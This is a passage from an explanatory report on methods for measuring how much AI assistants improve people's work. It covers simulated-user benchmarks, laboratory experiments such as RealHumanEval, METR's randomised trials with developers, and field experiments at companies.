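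With all three models, people using the RAG chatbot were more accurate than the chatbot alone, which was given the original question once. They did about equally well with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and worse with the smallest. Their advantage may not come from human judgement, because they could ask several times and each new wording could retrieve different passages. A program that rephrased the question might have gained some of the same advantage. Froma and colleagues also had no group using only the manual, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much people gained over working alone or whether there was synergy.

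People still missed errors in the chatbot's answers. One question was how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The chatbot often gave the time for a full circle, and many participants submitted it without noticing that turning around means half a circle.

ChatBench also differs from real use because its participants had promised not to use other tools, so their gain is measured against answering from memory and reasoning. Bean and colleagues let the control group use search engines and found no detectable benefit from the chatbots. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the large gains in ChatBench would probably have been smaller if everyone had been able to search the web.

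### Do better models narrow the gap?

ChatBench's two models date from 2024. If a newer model is better at working out what users mean, the gap between its solo accuracy and the accuracy of people using it should shrink. But the model's solo accuracy also rises, which leaves room for a larger gap. In ChatBench, the gap was larger with the stronger model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of biology experiments, worked on eight sets of biology tasks. Some could use several models for hours, while others could search the web but not use AI.

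Using the models raised people's accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The models alone often did better than people using them. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, the models scored 60.5% alone, compared with 42.2% for people using them.

People with the models clearly outperformed the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1%. This is weak evidence of synergy because a few participants found questions from that benchmark online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. Across the benchmarks, participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, as one would expect when the models are much more accurate than their users.

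The way novices ask for help may also limit what a strong model can do for them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Participants with LLMs needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. They also got further through the experimental procedures, even where they were no more likely to finish. According to the paper, experts write biology benchmark questions using technical terms that a novice may not know. Although the models could interpret images, 40% of participants with access never uploaded one. The benchmarks may therefore overstate how useful the models are to untrained novices, though novices with more training might achieve more than those in the trial did.

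### Static and interactive versions of 120 tasks

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment that Meta published in October, provides the closest comparison for models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays a person wearing smart glasses. The assistant sees what the person sees and gives instructions, which Gemini follows. The tasks include cleaning up a laboratory, finding a lost object and warning someone who is about to leave home with the fridge open. A task counts as solved only if every required object ends up in the right place and state.

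Wang and colleagues also made a static version of each of the 120 tasks. They stopped a recording just before the assistant had to give an answer or make a decision, and asked the model one question about it. Eight models took both versions:

| Model | Static tasks solved, out of 120 | Interactive tasks solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70 | 38 |
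| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 34 |

On average, the models solved 54% of the static tasks and 30% of the interactive ones. Fable 5.1 led on both, but static scores poorly predicted how the other models ranked on the interactive tasks. Opus 4.8 came last on the static tasks, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, but solved more interactive tasks than either.

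The size of the drop depended on the kind of task. When the assistant had to help with a decision, such as which of two suppliers was cheaper, the average fell only from 65% to 61%. When it had to prevent a mistake, it fell from 68% to 28%. The static version of these prevention tasks included a question about whether the person should be stopped, which prompted the model to look for a problem, while in the interactive version the model had to detect the problem without that prompt.

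Unlike ChatBench, this comparison does not isolate the person's effect, because a static task needs one good answer, while an interactive one may need many in a row. An assistant that gives the right instruction 85% of the time would get through six steps without a mistake only 38% of the time, even with a perfect partner. Wang and colleagues traced 70% to 86% of each model's first errors to misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened. Most of the failures therefore began with the assistant, before the simulated person could misunderstand anything.

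The person in these tests was also unusually cooperative, because the role consisted of following instructions. In ChatBench and the medical experiment, people had to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Wang and colleagues repeated 36 of the tasks with three real people carrying out the instructions in the simulator. With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, each completed 15 or 16 tasks, compared with 13 when Gemini played the person, which supports using Gemini for the role.

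The better Claude models were more helpful, but the gap between static and interactive scores did not consistently shrink in newer models. Claude Opus 5 solved 18 more static tasks than the older Opus 4.8 but only 6 more interactive ones, so its gap was almost twice as large as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.1 then improved on Opus 5 by about the same amount in both versions.

Some of the models did ask for information they lacked, such as by having the simulated person walk around to get a clearer view or turn a package over so they could read the label. A chatbot that asked for missing information might prevent many of the ChatBench failures in which people left out part of the problem. It would help less with the other failures, in which the chatbot gave the right answer and the person chose a different one.

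## Laboratory experiments that compare assistants on the same tasks

Multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of how well an assistant helps with longer work, such as writing a program or a report. In laboratory experiments, people work on whole tasks, and researchers measure how good the results are and how long they took. In a between-groups experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant one of several assistants or none, and everyone works on the same tasks under the same time limit. Comparing an assisted group with the unassisted group shows the gain over working alone, and comparing two assisted groups shows which assistant helps more. Software usually logs every action, so researchers can also look for what caused any difference.

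*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually thorough experiment of this kind with programmers. Its newest model is GPT-4o, so its figures are a poor guide to today's assistants. The study is still useful for its design and for its comparison of several models' benchmark scores with the speed of the people who used them.

### Thirty-five minutes of programming

The experiment had 243 participants, who worked with one of seven assistants or with none. Three of the assistants offered autocomplete, which suggested a continuation of the participant's code in grey text when they stopped typing for more than two seconds. The other four answered questions in a chat window. CodeLlama-7b and CodeLlama-34b (Meta's smaller and larger programming models) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each came in both forms, while GPT-4o came only as a chatbot.

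After a short tutorial, participants had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as they could. They could skip a task after 10 minutes, and they could not search the web. Of the 17 tasks, nine were short algorithmic problems, eight of them from the programming benchmark HumanEval. Four tasks involved completing or changing existing code, and four involved transforming data. Each participant got one of five sets of these tasks, and a program tested whether their code worked.

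Unlike in a benchmark run, the assistant did not see the task description and had to rely on what the participant typed. The chatbots could not see the code in the editor either. Mozannar and colleagues chose this design because a model cannot observe what a programmer at work intends. In some of the data tasks, even the participants had no written instructions. They saw a table before and after a transformation and had to work out the rule before they could ask for code to apply it.

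The design probably makes the assistants look worse than commercial products, some of which read the user's files. Participants often complained that the assistant lacked context.

### A large benchmark lead and a small gain in speed

Participants without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. The average was 78 seconds lower with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds lower with CodeLlama-34b and 60 seconds lower with GPT-4o, but 10 seconds higher with CodeLlama-7b. These figures combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.04, which means that if the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The p-values for CodeLlama-34b and GPT-4o were 0.12 and 0.10. The researchers added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment, so its participants may have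 differed from the others.

No assistant detectably changed the number of tasks people completed. Participants completed only 3.6 tasks on average, so even the time saved with GPT-3.5 would have allowed each person less than one extra task. Because the time measure covers only successful solutions, an assistant that enables someone to finish a hard task adds a slow success to its average, which can make it look less helpful than it was.

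Benchmark scores ranked the assistants in roughly the same order as their users' speed. CodeLlama-7b had the lowest scores and the slowest users, while GPT-3.5 scored higher than both CodeLlama models and had the fastest users. But the differences in speed were not proportional to the differences in score. Among the chatbots, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, and the interval of −11.2% to 24.6% means they may not have been faster at all. Users of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in speed.

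The intervals are so wide that the experiment can't rule out speed gains proportional to benchmark leads. If a 19% lead really made people only 2.8% faster, a proportional gain from an 85% lead would be 12.5%, well within the second interval. Still, speed cannot keep rising in proportion to benchmark scores, because asking questions and checking answers take time even with a perfect model.

The benefit also seemed to depend on the kind of task. People with an assistant were 26.3% faster on the data tasks and 17.1% faster when completing or changing code, but 11.4% slower on the algorithmic problems. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If the pattern is real, the assistants helped least on the tasks that most resembled the benchmark, perhaps because explaining a short puzzle takes almost as long as solving it.

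### Accepted, copied and kept

A company that sells a programming assistant cannot easily time its customers on identical tasks, but it can record what they do with the assistant's output. One common proxy measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of autocomplete suggestions that programmers accept. For chatbots, Mozannar and colleagues measured the share of replies from which people copied code. They could then check both measures against speed:

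| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% |

CodeLlama-34b ranked last in both acceptance and copying, although its users were faster than those of CodeLlama-7b. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, as could the differences in copying.

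Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Of the comments from people who used it for autocomplete, 54% mentioned missing context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. As a chatbot, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. These faults annoyed people but did not make them measurably slower overall.

The acceptance rate also depends on whether the user requested the suggestion. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept requested suggestions as automatic ones. A company could therefore raise the rate by showing fewer unrequested suggestions, even if its suggestions were no better. The rate also counts every suggestion equally, although a completed variable name saves a second and a correct function may save several minutes.

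Programmers also often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted in the editor, then delete it. To account for this, the researchers measured *persistence*, which is whether an accepted suggestion was still in the participant's code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the differences in speed. This is weak support for the measure, since a random ranking of three models would put CodeLlama-7b last a third of the time. Code can also survive for a minute because the programmer hasn't checked it yet.

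### Mathematicians rate correctness and helpfulness

Unlike code, which a program can test, a written proof needs a human reader to judge it. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) therefore had users rate the assistants. Volunteers ranging from undergraduates to professors used a platform called CheckMate to try to prove undergraduate-level theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each participant used all three models, on a different problem each time, without knowing which was which. After each conversation, they rated every reply for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 6. The 2023 preprint reports 25 entries containing 261 exchanges.

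Participants' ratings of correctness and helpfulness were closely related, with a correlation of 0.83. This may partly reflect their general impression of each reply, since the same person gave both ratings. Asking for separate ratings was still useful because some replies scored differently on the two. One reply from GPT-4 got 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it contained the outline of a correct proof and a relevant theorem. Other replies were entirely correct but so long-winded that participants found them only moderately helpful. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a co-author of the paper, asked GPT-4 for a network of eight points in which every point has three neighbours, it would typically go through the points one by one, listing each one's neighbours and remarking that there were three.

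The conversations also revealed a problem that a single-question test would miss. When participants pointed out a mistake, the model sometimes apologised but failed to correct it in its next answer. This could happen several times in a row until the participant gave up.

Some participants who doubted they could solve a problem alone rated wrong replies as completely correct. These are the people who most need an assistant, so someone else should check their ratings of correctness, as Collins and colleagues recommend for future studies. Ratings from live platforms have the same weakness, because users there also judge replies to their own questions. CheckMate also had no unassisted group, so it cannot show whether any of the models helped people prove more theorems.

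### Better models, similar grades

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) compared 13 models on professional work. It randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of the models or none. Their tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating suppliers' contracts, took 26 minutes on average. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it scored at least 5.

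On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the average grade was 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also had the models' own answers graded. Their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged above 6. But people's grades stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used. People using the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, therefore did better than both those models and people without AI, while people using the strongest models scored well below what those models scored alone.

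There were only 167 assisted submissions of this kind, but they are enough to show that people's grades rose less than the models' did. The regression results in the appendix imply that a tenfold increase in computing power changed people's grades by between −0.33 and +0.27 points, while the grades of the models alone rose by an estimated 0.51.

Merali concludes that people made the strongest models' work worse. But they may never have received work that good if they asked for help with only part of the task or described it incompletely, as many people did in ChatBench. The bonus also gave them no reason to aim for more than a 5. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with translators, Merali found that better models did improve people's work. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised grades by 0.25 points and cut the time translators took by 12.3%.

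The evidence on speed in the 2025 experiment is weaker than its summary suggests. Merali reports that each year of progress in models cut the time taken by 8%. But that calculation treats the unassisted group as if they had used a model from November 2022, so the trend partly reflects the difference between having AI and not having it. Among people with AI, a tenfold increase in computing power reduced time by about 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

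Merali also reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, or 50% without adjusting for profession and task. But the average time saving was only 143 seconds, from a baseline of about 27 minutes, and was not statistically significant.

Average earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls because very fast finishers have a large effect on average earnings. Two people who each take 20 minutes over a $15 task both earn $0.75 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 35, their average time is still 20 minutes, but their average earnings are $1.71 a minute.

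### One model, two assistants

The way an assistant presents a model's help also matters. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two assistants, both using GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that could not see the code and gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write most of the code themselves. Everyone had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe.

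The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about how their own code worked. In a second task, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot. The agent group no longer had a clear advantage, even though its members started with better code.

A fixed benchmark gives GPT-4.1 a single score, so it cannot distinguish the agent from the chatbot. An experiment that measured only the first task would have favoured the agent, which the students also preferred. The chatbot was deliberately restrictive, though, so the results don't show how the agent compares with an ordinary chatbot.

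*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that compared different kinds of AI help for 206 law students. When AI highlighted passages in legal complaints, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or the quality of their work.

### What 30 people per group can show

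Programmers differ greatly in speed, and in a small experiment those differences can hide the effect of the assistant. *Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

detectable difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / people per group)

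Completion times in RealHumanEval had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If that is the spread between participants, then at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study with 30 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 111 seconds or more, which is over a quarter of the time people took without help. Mozannar and colleagues had planned for 50 people per group, which would have lowered that minimum to 86 seconds. They recruited too few people, so they combined the autocomplete and chat versions of each model.

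Comparing two good assistants is even harder, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the difference between having help and having none. Detecting a difference of 30 seconds would take about 410 people per group. The lack of a significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is therefore poor evidence that they were equally useful.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If an assistant really saves 40 seconds and each group has 30 people, only an observed saving of about 77 seconds or more would be significant, which would happen in roughly one experiment in six. If only those experiments attracted attention, readers would think the assistant saved about twice as much time as it does, or more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for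 new claims about what AI causes. None of the time savings in RealHumanEval, compared with the unassisted group, would meet it.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) summarises two experiments of almost the same size that found very different effects. Peng and colleagues had 95 freelance programmers build a simple web server, and those with an AI assistant were 55.8% faster. At Google, Paradis and colleagues gave 96 developers a more realistic task, and those with AI were 21% faster. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the developers' skill and familiarity with the task. Chance may explain part of the gap. The people, tools and tasks also differed, and because each experiment used only one task, readers cannot tell how much the choice of task mattered.

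Having each person use both assistants removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares a new programming assistant with Claude Code this way. Participants spent 25 minutes on a task with each assistant, and the researchers varied the order and hid the assistants' names. If people's times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, then 30 people who each use both assistants give as precise a comparison as 120 people divided into two groups. But people may be more practised or more tired when they use the second assistant, and may carry over habits from the first.

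*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies like these should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power. This makes sense for discovering problems, as CheckMate did with only 25 entries. But someone choosing between two assistants also needs to know how large the difference is, which a description of a few people's behaviour cannot show.

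One person's behaviour can also distort the results when groups are very small. In *ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment on changing unfamiliar code, each group had five people. One member of the group without AI twice opened an AI overview in a web search by mistake. The researchers kept this person in the analysis because the overviews did not seem to have helped.

### Students, short tasks and replaced models

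In RealHumanEval, 80% of the participants were students, although many had professional experience. They worked on small, self-contained problems. An experienced developer on a large project may benefit less from an assistant, because they already know the code, or more, because they have more routine work to hand over. Trials in developers' own projects can test this directly.

Mozannar and colleagues also excluded 20 of the 263 people they recruited, because they had completed no tasks or had written no code for 15 minutes. Excluding people based on performance can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. If an assistant enables weak programmers to solve one task, they stay in the study, while similar people without an assistant are excluded. This makes the unassisted group look better than it should and the assistant's benefit look smaller.

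As in the medical experiment, developers have usually released newer models by the time the results come out. When Mozannar and colleagues wrote up their results, the service they had used no longer offered the CodeLlama models that the autocomplete groups had worked with. Balepur and colleagues published in July 2026 but used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Even Merali's experiment, whose results came out in December 2025, predates all the leading models of late 2026.

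Researchers can shorten the delay by reusing an experiment's design. The project page for *The RealHumanEval* provides the interface and the data, and some of the same researchers have adapted the interface to study assistants that offer help without being asked. But repeating the original experiment with a current model would require harder tasks, because the model might solve all the original ones. Mozannar and colleagues chose problems that GPT-4 could not solve perfectly so that people couldn't simply accept every suggestion.

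## Randomised trials on people's own work

In their jobs, people mostly work on projects they know and will have to maintain. A trial can preserve these conditions and randomise only whether the person may use AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, has run two such trials with programmers. In the first, AI made experienced developers slower, though they believed it had made them faster. The second gave weak evidence that newer tools save time, but many developers avoided working without AI, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

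### A coin flip for each task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

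Each task went through four steps:

1. The developer described the task and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
4. The developer reported the total time, including any changes after the review.

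Describing each task before random assignment keeps AI from changing what counts as a task. A programmer with an AI assistant might split one job into three or write longer code for the same purpose, so the number of finished jobs or lines of code could rise without more getting done.

The forecasts also gave the researchers a measure of difficulty that the coin flip could not affect. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group, judging by the forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression of roughly this form:

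log(time) = a + b × log(forecast time without AI) + c × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + error

The estimated change in time is e^c − 1. If c is 0.174, for example, tasks with AI allowed take 19% longer than equally difficult tasks without it.

Developers could also choose not to use AI when it was allowed, and they used none in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers labelled. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available, not of using it on every task.

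### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Before the random assignment, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economics experts predicted time savings of 39% and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

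The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster.

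People sometimes underestimate the time they save. In Peng and colleagues' web-server experiment, participants were 56% faster but estimated a gain of about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). An evaluator therefore cannot correct people's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations with surveys, interviews and screen recordings, and found support for five:

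- The developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They already knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down more on tasks they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI performed worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
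- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project does things.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

The evidence did not support other explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the leading models of the time, and the researchers found only 3 cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Unfamiliar code editors did not explain it either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower when they used AI.

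Lack of practice is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR provided, before the trial. Those who had used it slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and the latter did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But these comparisons split the work of 16 people into small groups, and Becker and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as speculative.

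The researchers did not claim that AI slows down most programmers. They thought it might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable AI or better prompting could help even the developers in the trial.

### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when it was becoming common to use AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out many steps of a programming task by themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

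| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later estimates are consistent with AI having made no difference. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that the change between the first trial and the returning developers' result is larger than chance would usually produce. But six of the original developers are missing from the later figure, and those who returned may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

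### Who and what went missing

Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. If the developers who refuse to take part are the ones AI helps most, the trial underestimates the average benefit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably biased the estimate in the same direction, because the people who gained most from AI had the most to lose by giving it up for half their tasks. Some of those who refused might have agreed for $150, so the refusals are not purely a sign that AI had improved.

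In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part in the trial said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial's result can depend heavily on which tasks people submit. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer doesn't submit three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers 14 hours of work and AI saves only 1 of them, or 7%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks, but it underestimates the saving across all the developer's work, even if the trial assigns tasks at random.

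Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Because developers drop these tasks after the coin flip, the two groups of tasks can stop being comparable, as could also happen with the exclusions in RealHumanEval. If developers mostly abandon tasks that are taking too long, the slowest work without AI is missing from the data, which makes AI look less helpful than it is.

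### What counts as time and as the same task

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose an agent works alone for 40 minutes and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Reporting all 50 minutes hides the benefit of being free to do other work, but reporting only 10 could exaggerate it if the developer had to keep checking on the agent and lost concentration on the other task.

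Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The time saved therefore understates the benefit of AI if developers used it to do a more thorough job, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

Agents also led some developers to switch to tasks that suited AI. If a developer would never have done a task by hand, saving ten hours on it is worth much less than ten hours of work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's analysis of how much AI speeds up research, gives examples of such work at METR, including a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Measuring AI's value by the time saved on this work would overstate it.

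### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR (2026) concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit, because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be those that AI speeds up most. This conclusion depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. Developers in the first trial misjudged its average effect, so their reluctance to work without it does not prove that it saves them time, though they may still be able to tell which tasks it helps with more.

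*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some evidence that developers can predict which tasks AI will speed up more. It reanalyses METR's public data and estimates that AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying several approaches and looking for a large difference, and did not calculate the estimates' uncertainty.

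TFD also includes a rough correction for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers are missing, and AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most responsive ones in the data, the overall saving rises to about 20%.

TFD makes clear that this is an illustration, not an estimate. Half is probably too high, since METR's survey found that up to half of developers withheld *some* tasks, and METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. But finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far more than any of TFD's estimates. We can't tell from the submitted tasks how common such savings were among the withheld ones.

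### Paying more, or assigning people instead of tasks

METR is considering several other designs. One is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, which should make developers more willing to submit all their tasks and finish them without AI. But at $150 an hour and the first trial's average of two hours per task, 800 tasks would cost about $240,000 in pay alone. Researchers would also learn little from a short trial about projects that last for weeks.

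METR could instead randomise by person, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up entirely, so even more people might refuse to take part or drop out.

Randomising by person is also less precise, because the differences between fast and slow developers no longer cancel out. Suppose there are n developers with m tasks each. One developer's times have a standard deviation of w from task to task, and developers' average times have a standard deviation of b. If AI has the same effect on everyone and each condition gets half of the tasks or people, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

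by task: √(4w² / (n × m))

by person: √(4(b² + w²/m) / n)

With 16 developers, 15 tasks each, a within-person standard deviation (w) of 80 minutes and a between-person standard deviation (b) of 40 minutes, the standard error is about 10 minutes when randomising by task and 23 minutes when randomising by person. Randomising by person would take 76 developers to match the precision of randomising by task. Giving each of the 16 developers more tasks would not be enough, because the differences between people would remain.

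### Field experiments at companies

Large employers have enough staff to randomise by person. In early experiments with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant released in 2022, companies gave some developers access, and researchers compared how much work developers completed with and without it. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues combined three such experiments, covering 4,867 developers, and found that access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

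The figures for two of the individual companies are lower than the combined figure. Developers with Copilot submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. These ranges come from a separate publication that does not cover the third company, which may explain the difference. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Cui and colleagues stressed that the company estimates were imprecise and that many developers did not comply with their assignment.

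Low compliance makes the average effect of offering an assistant smaller than its effect on the people who use it. If half of those offered it use it, and it raises their output by 20%, the whole group's output rises by only about 10%. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the group's average effect by the share who used the assistant because of the offer, here one half, but this doubles the margin of error.

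These experiments also lack the fixed tasks of METR's design. Becker and colleagues point out that developers with AI may divide the same work into more pull requests. Kwa examined the 10 developers in their trial who had completed pull requests both with and without AI, and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task with it. Counting lines of code would have suggested that AI made these developers more productive, although they took longer to finish with it.

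According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some later randomised field experiments with developers found a significant rise in pull requests, while others found no significant change in the number of pull requests that projects accepted. These results are hard to compare with other research because studies of AI and developers' productivity use many different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 across such studies, while a typical study used only five.

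A company that cannot give everyone a new assistant at once could use the delay to run an experiment. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one of the 16 researchers interviewed about measuring AI's effect on people's performance called such phased roll-outs an underused opportunity. For example, a hospital group that can equip only a few clinics each month could draw the order by lot and compare early clinics with those still waiting. This takes little extra effort because the company is introducing the assistant anyway, and nobody has to give up a tool they already have.

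### Keeping AI out of the control group

People in the control group can use another assistant while they wait for the official one. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger risk here than in a drug trial, where the control group usually cannot get the drug. Anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops or ask at the end who used AI, promising not to penalise those who admit it. People who have the assistant can also pass on what they learn from it to colleagues in the control group. Both problems make the groups more similar, so any benefit looks smaller.

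Researchers have to decide what counts as working without AI. METR's first trial banned generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. Programmers had automatic code completion before Copilot, so the benefit of an assistant depends partly on which older tools the control group has.

The assistant may change during a long trial. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives an update at the same time, the comparison remains fair but measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants receive it earlier, people meant to be using the same assistant are using different versions. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers a fixed version throughout a study.

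Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers. They finished faster with an AI agent and recovered better when they got stuck. The researchers published detailed logs of the sessions so that others could look for signs of bias, but they had no verified answers to check the reproductions against. When the work has to be graded by people, researchers can at least avoid telling the graders which work was done with AI.

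### Comparing two assistants on a set task

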